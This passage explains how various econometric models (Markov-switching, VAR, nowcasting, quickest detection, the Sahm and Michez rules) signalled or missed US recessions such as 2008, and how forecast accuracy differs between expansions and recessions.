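Most of the models in the table are Markov-switching models. Two exceptions are a VAR with an added recession index from Michael Dueker, a strategist at Russell Investments, and a set of thresholds from the economist Edward Leamer. Jeremy Nalewaik, a Federal Reserve economist, used GDI, the income-side measure of output, alongside GDP. Maximo Camacho, Gabriel Perez-Quiros and Pilar Poncela studied the euro area.

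| Date of signal | Model | Data | Months after US onset | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2008 | Dueker's VAR | GDP, inflation, interest rates | 1 | Yes |
| 3 April 2008 | Hamilton–Owyang state model | Employment in 48 states | 3 | Yes |
| April 2008 | Chauvet's factor model, payroll version | Monthly indicators, with payroll employment | 3 | Yes |
| 24 July 2008 | Euro-area factor model | Monthly and quarterly indicators | – | No, reconstructed |
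| August 2008 | Chauvet's factor model, household version | Monthly indicators, with household-survey employment | 7 | Unclear |
| 5 September 2008 | Hamilton's unemployment model | Unemployment rate | 8 | Yes |
| September 2008 | Nalewaik's model | GDI and GDP | 8 | Yes, after internal use at the Fed |
| 19 October 2008 | Leamer's thresholds | Employment, unemployment, industrial production | 9 | Yes |
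| 1 December 2008 | NBER committee | Many series, no fixed formula | 11 | Yes |
| 1 January 2009 | Chauvet–Piger rule | Four monthly indicators | 12 | Rule public, but that month's update missed |
| 30 January 2009 | GDP-only index | GDP | 12 | Yes |

No model in the table signalled the US recession before it began. The table gives no delay for the euro-area model because that model describes a different recession. Its recession probability jumped from 3.8% on 24 June 2008 to 98.1% on 24 July, then stayed above 69% until the following April. Camacho and his colleagues calculated each day's probability using only the data available that day, but they already knew there had been a recession. Hamilton thought the approach extremely promising, though he worried that a model with so many estimated parameters might do worse on new data.

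### The earliest call

Dueker (2008), in *Predicting recession*, came closest to forecasting the recession. His model, the Qual VAR, contains GDP growth, core inflation, the slope of the yield curve, the federal funds rate and an unobserved business-cycle index. He estimates the index so that it is generally positive in the NBER's expansions and negative in its recessions. Because the VAR includes the index, the model can forecast it any number of quarters ahead.

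Using data up to 2007Q4, Dueker estimated the probability of recession at above about 35% in each of the first two quarters of 2008. He treated 35% as the threshold for signalling a recession because models like his rarely give probabilities above 50%, and the long-run average is only about 17%. He based the threshold mainly on the model's behaviour around a single recession, that of 2001.

Dueker also ran the model on older data vintages. With data from a year earlier, it gave a probability of more than 50% of a recession in 2008Q1, which would have been an excellent warning if he had published it then. But its two-quarter-ahead forecasts also produced a false alarm for the second half of 2007.

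Dueker argued that avoiding a recession would be unprecedented, because the index had never fallen so close to zero without one. A reader objected that the index had crossed zero in every past recession but did not cross it in the forecast. Dueker replied that the estimation method forces the index across zero at past turning points, whereas a forecast crosses zero only if the probability of recession exceeds 50%. This answers the objection but also weakens his argument, because he had compared a forecast with past values fitted to the NBER's dates.

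In December, Dueker reported in *Predicting the trough and a jobless recovery* that a monthly version of the model, using payroll employment and credit spreads, had pointed to a recession for most of 2008. The exceptions were July and August, for which the probability fell to about 50%.

### Employment before GDP

Comparing the state employment model with the GDP index gives the clearest evidence that the choice of data mattered, because Hamilton and Owyang adapted their model from the method behind the index. The employment model signalled a recession in April 2008, and the GDP index did so in January 2009. Payrolls had been falling since December 2007, while the GDP figures still showed growth.

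Each of 48 states can be in recession or not, which gives about 281 trillion possible combinations. Hamilton and Owyang allowed only five, according to Econbrowser's *Regional propagation of business cycles*. All the states are expanding in one and in recession in another. In the other three, only a cluster of states is in recession. One cluster, concentrated in the southeast and midwest, sometimes entered recessions a quarter before the rest of the country. *The Propagation of Regional Recessions* (Hamilton and Owyang, 2012) also found that oil-producing and agricultural states sometimes had recessions of their own.

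The model put the start of the recession in 2007Q2, two quarters before the NBER's peak. That was probably too early, because national payroll employment kept rising until December 2007, but the model correctly signalled that a recession was under way by April 2008. Hamilton used revised data, called the results preliminary and did not want to put too much emphasis on them.

The two versions of Chauvet's model signalled the recession four months apart. They differ mainly in whether they measure employment with the payroll survey, which asks employers how many jobs they have filled, or the household survey, which asks people whether they are working. According to the NBER, household employment rose temporarily in April 2008 while payrolls kept falling, which probably delayed the signal from the household version. Chauvet believes that payrolls are better for identifying peaks and household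 employment for identifying troughs.

There is little record of these two signals. Hamilton mentions the April announcement in a footnote, without giving a probability, and says that the household version "would have sent a signal" in August. In early September, a reader on Econbrowser reported that Chauvet's website showed a recession probability of 63.5%. That counts as a signal at a 50% threshold, but not at the 80% threshold that she and Piger recommended.

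Hamilton's unemployment model is based on the fact that unemployment rises faster than it falls. In the model, the unemployment rate depends on its two previous values and on a constant that is higher in recessions, so a rapid increase raises the estimated probability of recession. Econbrowser's *Recession indicators* (2008), published on 24 August, put the probability of recession at 69%. After the government reported on 5 September that unemployment had jumped to 6.1%, *Rising unemployment* (Hamilton, 2008) raised that probability to 95%. The model also gave a 14% probability that the economy had just entered a severe recession, the highest since October 1982.

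Hamilton's graph of past recessions showed smoothed probabilities, which use later data and so made the model's record look cleaner than it would have been at the time. Smoothing did not inflate the 95% probability for the latest month, because no later data existed yet. He concluded that the employment figures showed the country was "now definitely in a recession". In July, by comparison, the DSGE model with credit spreads had forecast about zero growth for the last quarter of the year.

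### Income before GDP

GDI also looked worse than GDP. Econbrowser's *Gross domestic income and recessions* (2008) compared the two in September.

| Annualized real growth, % | 2007Q4 | 2008Q1 | 2008Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −0.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| GDI | −0.8 | −0.5 | 1.8 |

GDI had fallen for two quarters in a row, so it met the two-quarter rule, which GDP did not meet until January 2009. By September, Nalewaik's model gave a strong recession signal for all three quarters. He had been sending its results to colleagues at the Federal Reserve every quarter since 2006, so they may have seen the signal earlier. They could not have seen one based on fourth-quarter income before about the end of March, because the BEA does not have the profit data for that quarter's GDI until its third GDP estimate.

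The GDI data explain only part of the signal's strength. If we run the NBER-based filter from the GDP example on these GDI figures, starting from the same 2.3%, the recession probabilities are 19%, 41% and 33%, compared with 15%, 22% and 13% for GDP. GDI therefore roughly doubles the probability for 2008Q1 but leaves it below 50%. The rest of the signal must come from the way Nalewaik's model combines the two series and from its parameters.

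Economists disagree about whether GDI is generally a better guide than GDP. Nalewaik (2012), in *Estimating Probabilities of Recession in Real Time Using GDP and GDI*, found that GDI had done better than GDP at recognising the start of recessions in real-time data. Nalewaik (2010), in *The Income- and Expenditure-Side Estimates of U.S. Output Growth*, reported that revisions and comparisons with many other cyclical series also favoured GDI. Hamilton accepted that GDI would have given an earlier signal in 2008, but found the GDI-based probabilities less reliable in some earlier episodes. He would still choose GDP if he had to pick one series for the next recession. Nalewaik's evidence is stronger on detecting the start of a recession, though forecasters can avoid the choice by using both series.

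### The false recovery of October 2008

Some models that used monthly data still signalled the recession late. Chauvet and Piger's model used much the same four series as the payroll version of Chauvet's model, but its rule signalled nine months after her April announcement. One reason is that sales figures come out a month later than the other series, so Piger published each month's recession probability about two months after the month ended. The probability first passed 50% in the report for August, published on 1 November 2008.

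The recession probability then fell from 99.2% for September to 16.1% for October. The NBER noted that part of October's rebound in industrial production came from oil production resuming after the September hurricanes, and the index was still 4.7% below its January level. Chauvet's household version also briefly indicated that the recession might be over.

The rule still produced a recession call from the October data, because the revised probabilities for July, August and September were all above its 80% threshold. It placed the start in February 2008, one month after the onset implied by the NBER's peak. A forecaster following the model on 1 January 2009 would have announced that a recession had begun almost a year earlier, even though the latest reading suggested it might already have ended. Piger missed that month's update because of the holidays and other commitments, so the call was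 not published that day.

The rule also requires three consecutive months below 20% before the recession signal ends, so the October reading alone could not end it. A forecaster who reacted to single months would have announced a recovery in the quarter when GDP fell fastest.

### How much credit the early models deserve

Hamilton would not rely on the state employment model or his own unemployment model to call the next recession. In August 2008 he wrote on Econbrowser that having more variables and rules to choose from may make a model appear to fit past data better, but may also cause more problems in new situations. He therefore would officially declare a recession only on the basis of the simple GDP index, even though he thought the employment data were already strong evidence of one.

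The economist Barkley Rosser recalled on Econbrowser that Hamilton had told him even earlier, in April 2008, that he thought the country had been in recession since about the end of 2007. The GDP index's late call therefore reflects the deliberate limits of its rule more than Hamilton's own view.

Economists remember the models that predicted the recession in early 2008 because it happened, but other models predicted no recession at the time. A reader of Dueker's February article had found that some models implied a recession was almost unavoidable while others showed none ahead. In August, another reader reported that Ray Fair's large model of the US economy was not predicting anything close to a recession. These comments are anecdotal, but they show that someone choosing a model in early 2008 could easily have chosen one that missed the recession.

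The same data could give different answers depending on the threshold. Leamer and Medberry (2008), in *What's a Recession, Anyway?*, found in August that the data through June did not yet meet their criteria for a recession. One criterion was a fall of more than 0.5% in payrolls over six months, and in early September the fall was only 0.3%. But payrolls were 0.2% lower than a year before, and the blog Calculated Risk treated any twelve-month fall as a recession signal. Hamilton preferred the twelve-month test, which had also held up well in data as originally published.

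When the GDP index signalled the recession depends heavily on the threshold used. The readings below come from several reports published at the time, and each reading came out with the first GDP estimate for the following quarter.

| Quarter assessed | Published | Recession index, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2007Q1 | July 2007 | 26.2 |
| 2007Q2 | October 2007 | 9.5 |
| 2007Q3 | January 2008 | 7.7 |
| 2007Q4 | April 2008 | 26.9 |
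| 2008Q1 | July 2008 | 38.4 |
| 2008Q2 | October 2008 | 46.1 |
| 2008Q3 | January 2009 | 88.4 |

With Dueker's 35% threshold, the index would have signalled a recession in July 2008, four months before the NBER's committee did. With a 25% threshold, it would have signalled one in July 2007, while the economy was still expanding.

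## Forecast accuracy in expansions and in recessions

The average error of growth forecasts over many years mostly reflects accuracy in expansions, because most quarters belong to them. Researchers who score expansions and recessions separately find that elaborate models rarely beat a simple autoregression in expansions. Some do much better in recessions, mainly once data on the current quarter start to arrive.

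### One benchmark and seven rivals

*Forecasting Output* (Chauvet and Potter, 2013) compares forecasts of quarterly US GDP growth from 1992 to 2010, made using only data available at the time. It scores them separately for the NBER's expansions and recessions. The benchmark is an AR(2). Two of the other models are nonlinear and use only GDP. One has Markov switching, and the other takes into account how far output has fallen below its earlier peak. The comparison also includes a VAR, a BVAR, a DSGE model, a Markov-switching dynamic factor model and the Blue Chip survey.

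In expansions, no other model clearly beat the AR(2), though the DSGE model and a VAR with financial variables did relatively well. This is consistent with Charles Nelson's 1972 finding that simple autoregressions generally forecast better than a very large model built by the Federal Reserve, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania.

Errors were larger in recessions than in expansions, and the models also differed more from one another. The table is based on the summary of results in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (Siliverstovs, 2017).

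| Forecast | Recession regime? | Data besides GDP? | Accuracy in recessions, compared with the AR(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov-switching autoregression | Yes | No | No significant gain |
| Depth-of-recession autoregression | Partly | No | No significant gain |
| VAR and BVAR | No | Yes | Worse |
| DSGE model | No | Yes | Slightly better, not significantly |
| Switching factor model | Yes | Yes | Significantly better |
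| Blue Chip survey | No formal one | Yes, plus news and judgement | Significantly better |

Chauvet and Potter rated the switching factor model above the Blue Chip forecast for the timing and depth of the fall in output. The model combined a recession regime with several indicators, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered. Neither a recession regime nor a few extra series was enough on its own. Chauvet and Potter concluded that forecasters could gain a lot by using separate models for normal times and for abrupt changes.

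### How a nowcast uses monthly data

Siliverstovs tested a different kind of model, which combines quarterly GDP with monthly indicators. Economists call this mixed-frequency nowcasting. Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark and Massimiliano Marcellino had published the model in 2015. It splits each monthly series into three quarterly ones, which hold the values for the first, second and third months of each quarter. With a single indicator w, the regression for a quarter that has just ended is

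growthₜ = a + b × growthₜ₋₁ + c₁w₁ₜ + c₂w₂ₜ + c₃w₃ₜ + error

where w₁ₜ is the indicator's value in the first month of quarter t, and so on. Earlier in the quarter, the forecaster uses a shorter regression with only the months already published. There are four forecast dates for each quarter, and each has its own regression. For the last quarter of 2008, the latest available data would have been as follows.

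| Forecast date | GDP | Payrolls and factory orders | Industrial production and retail sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October 2008 | April–June | September | August |
| Early November 2008 | July–September | October | September |
| Early December 2008 | July–September | November | October |
| Early January 2009 | July–September | December | November |

The largest version uses 12 indicators, including business surveys, jobs, production, sales, housing starts, share prices and interest rates. At the last date it has 34 coefficients to estimate, so Bayesian estimation pulls them towards zero to limit the noise. The model is linear and uses the same coefficients in expansions and recessions.

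Siliverstovs forecast GDP growth for every quarter from 1985Q1 to 2011Q3 using the data as published at the time, and compared the forecasts with the second official GDP estimate. By his count, 93 of these quarters were in expansions and 14 in recessions. The table gives the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) in percentage points of annualized growth. The orders model uses only one indicator, a monthly survey of new orders in manufacturing.

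| | First month of quarter | Second month | Third month | Month after quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expansions** | | | | |
| AR(2) | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Orders model | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| 12-indicator model | 1.70 | 1.68 | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| **Recessions** | | | | |
| AR(2) | 4.34 | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| Orders model | 4.01 | 3.26 | 2.66 | 2.37 |
| 12-indicator model | 3.71 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 1.56 |

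In expansions, three months of extra data barely improved the estimates. Predicting the historical average every quarter would have given an error of only 1.71 points, so the AR(2)'s lags barely helped either.

In recessions, the AR(2)'s error was more than twice as large as in expansions, and it fell only a little as new GDP figures came out. The orders survey alone cut the error at the last date from 3.73 to 2.37 points. With all 12 indicators, the error was 1.56 points, slightly less than in expansions. A version with five indicators was nearly as accurate, with errors of 1.84 points in recessions and 1.57 in expansions.

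Chauvet and Potter found that growth is much harder to forecast in recessions than in expansions. Siliverstovs agrees for models with little information, but finds that the difference disappears once a model has enough data on the quarter being forecast. He concludes that forecasters with that much data don't need separate models for expansions and recessions.

His result is about recognising a fall in output and provides little evidence about foreseeing one. In the first week of a recession quarter, the 12-indicator model's error was still 3.71 points. It reached its low level about two months later, after much of the damage had happened. According to Hlouskova and Fortin (2026), mixed-frequency data typically improve forecasts up to one or two quarters ahead.

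Some indicators helped much more than others. At the last date, payrolls cut the AR(2)'s recession error by 31%, the overall manufacturing survey by 29% and share prices by 2%. The Treasury bill rate raised the error by 11%. These results fit the evidence from the yield curve, whose signal is best about a year ahead and poor at short horizons.

The method of combining the indicators also affected accuracy. Siliverstovs averaged the forecasts of 12 one-indicator models, giving more weight to those that had recently been accurate. The best average cut the recession error by 22%, compared with 58% for the model that used all the data together. The averages severely underestimated the depth of the 2007–09 recession, probably because they included many forecasts that had hardly moved, whereas a single regression can add up bad news from several indicators.

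### A missing regime or missing data

One explanation for why standard models do badly in recessions is that the economy behaves differently then and the models have no regime to represent this. The other is that the models would work well enough with more recent data.

For the current quarter, Siliverstovs's results strongly support the data explanation, because his model was equally accurate in expansions and recessions with fixed coefficients. Orders and payrolls measure activity in the same quarter as the GDP figure, so their relationship to GDP can be similar in both phases. An autoregression instead predicts this quarter's growth from last quarter's, and that relationship differs between the phases.

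How long the weakness lasts matters more the further ahead the forecaster looks. Wieland and Wolters found that giving their models the professionals' estimate of the current quarter barely changed the forecasts beyond the next quarter. A recession regime might help at those longer horizons, as financial frictions did in the New York Fed's forecasts of the slow recovery. A model can also combine monthly data, which show that output is falling, with a recession regime, which affects how long the model predicts the weakness will last.

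Neither Chauvet and Potter's comparison nor Siliverstovs's fully separates the two explanations. A better test would be to estimate a linear model and a switching model on the same monthly data and score both at the same forecast dates.

### Nonlinear models without monthly data

The largest test of nonlinearity by itself is Ferrara, Marcellino and Mogliani (2012), in *Macroeconomic forecasting during the Great Recession*. They compared a linear autoregression with several nonlinear ones for 23 economic series in each of 19 countries. Two of the nonlinear types have the form

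yₜ₊ₕ = (1 − G)(a₁ + b₁yₜ) + G(a₂ + b₂yₜ) + error

where G lies between zero and one and determines the weight on each set of coefficients. In a threshold model, G jumps from zero to one when a chosen variable z falls below a cutoff c. Here z is a past value of the series or a recent change in it. In a smooth-transition model, G changes gradually, for example according to

G = 1/(1 + exp[γ(z − c)/σ])

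where σ is the standard deviation of z and γ determines how abrupt the change is. The test also included Markov-switching autoregressions and models whose coefficients drift over time.

Ferrara and colleagues made forecasts one and four quarters ahead for 2004 to 2009. The nonlinear models beat the linear one in about 40% of cases, slightly more often in 2004–06 than in 2007–09. Among the nonlinear models, those with drifting coefficients did best. Forecasts of interest rates and prices improved most, as did forecasts for Japan.

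In the version published in 2015, Ferrara and colleagues put the share at 40% to 45% and described the gains as generally limited. They argue that the recession looks more like a series of unusually large shocks than a change in how the economy works. Such a change should have given nonlinear models an advantage in 2007–09, but on average it did not appear.

That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A nonlinear model has to estimate its recession coefficients from very few quarters, so it could forecast badly even if recessions do follow different rules. Each model also used only past values of the series it was forecasting, so the threshold and smooth-transition models could change their coefficients only after the published figures had moved. This made them late for much the same reason as a linear autoregression. The results are good evidence against relying on nonlinearity alone,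 but they don't show how well a recession regime combined with monthly indicators would forecast.

Balcilar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Was the Recent Downturn in US GDP Predictable?*, were more positive about nonlinear models. They gave 12 models the same three series (GDP, inflation and the Treasury bill rate) and compared their accuracy for 1999–2006. They then used the best linear, nonlinear and nonparametric statistical models, the best DSGE model and a random walk benchmark to forecast GDP from 2007 to mid-2012 without using any later data.

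Only the DSGE model predicted a recession. The other models, including a Markov-switching VAR, predicted that GDP would keep rising. Unlike a linearised model, the DSGE model included squared terms, so a large shock could have a more than proportional effect. It predicted a peak in 2009Q1 and a trough in 2009Q3, whereas the actual peak was in 2007Q4 and the trough in 2009Q2. Balcilar and colleagues describe the forecast downturn as four quarters late, although the two peaks are five quarters apart.

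This is weak evidence that the nonlinearity helped. The final comparison left out the linear version of the same DSGE model, which might also have predicted a recession. The nonlinear model's lead in 1999–2006 also depended on how the researchers removed the trend from GDP. When they used the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a common way to estimate a smooth trend, four other models forecast more accurately. Balcilar and colleagues object that this filter uses later data, which a real forecaster would not have. The objection is fair, but the ranking still looks fragile. Predicting one recession more than a year late could also be luck.

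In their work on financial frictions and threshold VARs, Alessandri and Mumtaz report that some models could have given a credible warning before the 2007–09 recession. They also find that differences in accuracy between models are partly predictable, so a forecaster can make a reasonable guess about which will do better next.

### Structural models in each phase

Rankings of DSGE models also differ between expansions and recessions. In *Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions*, Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel (2026) compared 11 DSGE models and two BVARs on data for the United States and the euro area. No model was best throughout. Simple models did well in stable periods and at short horizons. Richer DSGE models, with financial frictions, more flexible inflation targets or a more detailed labour market, improved forecasts in recessions.

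The BVARs were particularly good at forecasting interest rates, especially in expansions. Features added for one crisis, such as special shocks for the COVID-19 pandemic, helped only temporarily. The models' rankings also changed with the variable, the forecast horizon and the measure of accuracy.

These results agree with earlier evidence that including credit data and financial frictions in a model helps in a crisis but can make forecasts worse in calm years. Čapek and colleagues recommend keeping a varied set of models and choosing between them according to the circumstances. This is difficult at the start of a recession, when nobody knows for certain which phase the economy is in.

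### What an average over all quarters hides

Most studies still report one forecast error for the whole test period. At the last forecast date, this error was 22% lower for Siliverstovs's 12-indicator model than for the AR(2) model. That figure describes neither phase well, because the 12-indicator model's error was 4% lower than the AR(2)'s in expansions and 58% lower in recessions.

The published errors are enough to work out where the improvement came from. Squaring each RMSFE and multiplying it by the number of quarters gives the total squared error:

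| Total squared error | 93 expansion quarters | 14 recession quarters | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(2) | 266 | 194 | 460 |
| 12-indicator model | 247 | 34 | 281 |
| Reduction | 19 | 160 | 179 |

Recessions made up 13% of the quarters but accounted for about 90% of the reduction in forecast error. Siliverstovs shows the same pattern by plotting the running total of the difference in squared errors, which is mostly flat in expansions and jumps in recessions. In most years, the model's improvement was smaller than the overall 22%.

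*Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters* (Siliverstovs and Wochner, 2020) found the same pattern beyond GDP when it compared factor models with autoregressions for 216 US economic series. For at least two-thirds of the series, the average over all quarters overstated the factor models' relative accuracy in expansions and understated it in recessions. A model can even look significantly more accurate on average when it is less accurate most of the time.

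The same problem affects forecasts of risk. These forecasts give a range of possible outcomes, and are often scored by the logarithm of the probability density they gave to the actual figure. Siliverstovs tested AR(2) forecasts with and without changing volatility, which lets the range narrow in calm periods and widen in turbulent ones. At the first forecast date, changing volatility raised the average score by 0.30 in expansions but lowered it by 0.36 in recessions, so the forecasts typically gave the actual growth rate about 35% more density in expansions and 30% less in recessions.

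With changing volatility, the average score for the whole period rose by 0.21, but after years of steady growth the model's forecast range had become so narrow that a collapse fell far outside it. For the 12-indicator model, changing volatility also lowered the recession score in the first two months of the quarter, but raised it from the third month, when the monthly data had moved the central forecast closer to the actual figure.

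### Few recessions and one extreme quarter

Separate scores for expansions and recessions are more informative than a combined score, but the recession score depends on very few observations. Half of Siliverstovs's 14 recession quarters are from 2007–09, and the rest are from two mild recessions. Counted the same way, Chauvet and Potter's period contains 11 recession quarters, seven of them from 2007–09. A model that suited that recession would therefore get a good recession score in both studies.

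If forecast errors were independent and normally distributed, the standard error of an RMSFE would be about 7% with 93 quarters and 19% with 14. The true uncertainty in recessions is larger, because errors in the same recession tend to have the same sign. A 58% reduction is probably still too large to be due to chance. But the recession errors of the models using payrolls, the overall manufacturing survey and housing starts lie between 2.57 and 2.65 points, which is too close to rank those indicators.

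Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, examined 21 weekly nowcasts for each quarter from 2002 to mid-2020. The New York Fed published the nowcasts from 2016 onward and simulated the earlier ones. In expansions, its model was at best about as accurate as the historical average. In recessions, its mean squared error was about 90% lower than that of the historical average, so its root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) was about 68% lower.

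The recession result combines seven quarters from 2007–09 with the first two quarters of 2020. In the second quarter of 2020, GDP fell at an annual rate of 31.7%. A forecast of 2.5% growth would have been wrong by 34.2 percentage points, a squared error of about 1,170. The same forecast for 2008Q4, the worst quarter of the financial crisis, would have had a squared error of about 76, using the second official estimate. The second quarter of 2020 therefore counts as much as about 15 quarters like 2008Q4.

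The nowcasts made in early March 2020 did not signal a severe recession. From mid-April they were strongly negative and close to the later official estimates. The model was useful well before the GDP figure came out at the end of July, but only after the collapse had begun.

Researchers also have to decide which quarters count as recession. Siliverstovs includes the quarter of the peak, such as 2007Q4, even though most of that quarter belongs to the expansion. For forecasts of growth over a year, Siliverstovs and Wochner extend each recession by three quarters, because growth over four quarters reaches its low point later than growth over one. Their conclusions held with other definitions, but the choice can matter when a study has so few recession quarters.

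### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only in recessions rewards people who always predict one, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. After a collapse, attention turns to the people who predicted it, including those who are always pessimistic.

The two-regime example used for the autoregression shows how misleading the reward can be. One forecaster is a permanent pessimist, who predicts the recession average of −1.2% every quarter. The other is an informed forecaster, who knows which regime the economy was in last quarter and predicts average growth given that regime.

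| RMSFE, percentage points | Recession quarters | Expansion quarters | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent pessimist | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Historical average every quarter | 5.8 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Informed forecaster | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

The pessimist has the lowest error in recessions despite using no information. The informed forecaster does worse there because the first quarter of each recession comes as a surprise. Nobody could avoid that surprise without also predicting many recessions that never come. Over all quarters, the informed forecaster is the most accurate and the pessimist is by far the worst.

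Scoring forecasts only on recession quarters favors pessimistic forecasts, because the scorer picks those quarters after learning how they turned out. The forecaster had to predict without knowing whether the economy would be in recession, so a fair score has to include the quarters when a pessimistic forecast would have been wrong.

Siliverstovs's housing-starts model is a milder case. At the last forecast date, its recession error was 2.64 points, compared with 3.73 for the AR(2), so it looked as useful as payrolls. But its error in expansions was 2.00 points, 18% worse than the AR(2)'s, and over all quarters it was no better than the AR(2). After the recession, the model severely underestimated growth because house-building stayed depressed while the rest of the economy recovered. Kolasa and Rubaszek's DSGE model with housing also did well in the crisis largely because its forecasts had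 been pessimistic for years.

The 12-indicator model passes this test, because its large gain in recessions came without any loss at the last date in expansions. The test is harder to apply to Chauvet and Potter's proposal to keep a separate model for recessions. Such a model may forecast very well in the quarters that the NBER later assigns to recessions, but its users would also rely on its forecasts whenever they wrongly believed that a recession had begun.

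One way to avoid the dilemma is to group quarters by what forecasters knew when they made the forecast. For example, a researcher could score every quarter for which a model had forecast a recession probability above 30%, whether or not a recession followed. The group would include both recessions and false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicted a recession would no longer have an automatic advantage.

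## Early detection and false alarms

Anyone who uses a recession probability has to decide how high it must be before they act on it. Acting at 30% instead of waiting for 90% gives earlier warning but more false alarms. Since 2008, economists have looked for rules that shorten the delay without adding many false alarms, mostly by using unemployment and job vacancies. Several of these rules did well on past recessions but signalled one in 2023–24 that did not happen.

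### Why a good early signal is often wrong

Fifteen US recessions began between April 1929 and December 2021, or about one every six years. The chance that a recession starts in any given month of an expansion is therefore only about 1.5%.

Suppose a very good monthly indicator gives a weak reading in 90% of recession months and 2% of expansion months. Out of 1,000 months that each follow a month of expansion, a recession starts in 15. The indicator is weak in 13.5 of those 15 on average and in about 20 of the other 985, so most of its weak readings in these months are false alarms.

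The forecaster can wait for a second weak reading in a row. How much this helps depends on whether false readings tend to repeat.

| Rule | Correct signals per 1,000 months | False alarms | Share of signals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak reading | 13.5 | 19.7 | 41% |
| Two in a row, false readings independent | 12.2 | 0.4 | 97% |
| Two in a row, half of false readings repeat | 12.2 | 9.9 | 55% |

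The last row is more realistic because a strike or a jump in the number of people looking for work can distort the figures for several months.

A signal with a 41% chance of being right is still useful, because it raises the probability of recession from 1.5% to 41%. Whether to act on it depends on the harm done by acting during an expansion, F, and by failing to act during a recession, M. Acting is better when the probability of recession is above F/(F + M). If a missed recession does three times as much harm as a false alarm, that threshold is 25% and one weak reading is enough to act on. The threshold rises to 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, in which case the forecaster should wait.

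### Quickest detection

Waiting usually means a delay rather than a complete miss, and new data keep arriving. Statisticians study this kind of problem under the name quickest detection. In its Bayesian form, the forecaster looks for the rule that minimises

P(signal before the onset) + c × (expected months of delay after it)

where c is the cost of one month's delay as a share of the cost of a false alarm.

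π is the probability that a recession has already started. The forecaster updates it as in the Hamilton filter, raising it to π + 0.015(1 − π) before each reading. In the example, a weak reading is 0.90/0.02, or 45, times as likely in a recession as outside one. Starting from zero, π rises to 41% after one weak reading and 97% after two, if the readings' errors are independent. If the second reading is normal instead, π falls to 7%.

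In this simple setting, the best rule is to signal as soon as π passes a fixed threshold. Signalling now has a 1 − π probability of being a false alarm. Waiting a month has an expected penalty of c × π, but may show that the weak reading was a fluke. The larger c is, the lower the threshold. The GDP-based recession index also uses a fixed threshold, and quickest detection adds a way to derive one from the penalties for false alarms and delay.

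*Monitoring recessions* (Li, Sheng and Yang, 2021) applied the method to four monthly indexes of US activity and tested it in real time on five recessions. The method gave turning points similar to the NBER's. *Sequential Methodology for Signaling Business Cycle Turning Points* (Golosnoy and Hogrefe, 2009) used a cumulative sum rule instead. In its standard form, this rule adds each month's evidence for a recession to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and signals a recession when the total passes a limit. The rule needs no estimate of how often recessions start, and it detected peaks and troughs well compared with a Markov-switching factor model.

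In practice, nobody knows c, and it differs between users. A central bank can reverse a small interest-rate cut within months, but a government cannot easily take back money it has sent to households.

### The Sahm and Michez rules

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed her rule in 2019 as an automatic trigger for exactly such payments. It uses only the unemployment rate u. The forecaster takes the three-month average

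ūₜ = (uₜ + uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂)/3

and subtracts the lowest value of that average over the past 12 months. The rule signals a recession when the difference reaches 0.5 percentage points.

We can work out what it would have shown in 2008 from the unemployment rates published at the time. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 4.47%, in the spring of 2007.

| 2008 | January | February | March | April | May |
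|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, % | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Three-month average, % | 4.87 | 4.90 | 4.93 | 4.97 | 5.20 |
| Rise from the low, points | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The rule would have signalled a recession in early May, when the April figure came out, seven months before the NBER's announcement. This was about a month after the earliest employment models and four months before Hamilton's unemployment model. With today's revised figures, the indicator already reaches 0.53 in February. Revisions of about a tenth of a point moved the signal by two months, even though economists generally consider unemployment data much less prone to revision than GDP.

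The Sahm rule did not exist in 2008, and Sahm designed it knowing what had happened. It works less well on data from before 1960. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026) lists false US signals in 1934, 1947 and 1959.

Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez's Michez rule combines the Sahm indicator with a matching one for job vacancies, which fall when unemployment rises in a recession. The vacancy indicator measures how far the three-month average vacancy rate has fallen from its 12-month high. The rule uses the smaller of the two indicators. If unemployment has risen by 0.6 points but vacancies have fallen by only 0.1, the combined indicator is 0.1 and there is no signal.

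Because the Michez rule requires both series to move, noise in just one cannot cause a false alarm. If each series independently gave a false reading in 5% of expansion months, both would do so in 0.25%. Michaillat and Saez could therefore lower the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.3 points, which lets the rule detect recessions sooner. In *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, Michaillat (2025) reports that the Sahm rule detected recessions an average of 2.7 months after they began, with a maximum delay of seven months. The Michez rule took 1.2 months on average and three at most.

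The Michez rule has two thresholds. *Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) treats a reading of 0.3 as a sign that a recession may have begun and a reading of 0.8 as certainty that one has. The indicator stood at 0.54 for August 2024, 48% of the way from the lower threshold to the upper, so the paper puts the probability of recession at 48%.

### The slowdown of 2023–24

The Sahm rule signalled a recession in early August 2024, after unemployment had risen from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.3% in July 2024. The yield curve was still signalling one too, but no recession followed.

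Sahm had warned that this could happen. In a column excerpted in Metals Mine's *Why might this time be different?*, she called indicators like hers "empirical regularities from the past, not laws of nature". She explained that after years of labour shortages, people were returning to work slightly faster than employers were creating jobs. Layoff data fit her account. New claims for unemployment benefits rise sharply in an ordinary recession, but according to the Federal Reserve's *Assessing Recession Risks with State-Level Data* (2026), they had fallen back to their 2019 level in 2022 and stayed there.

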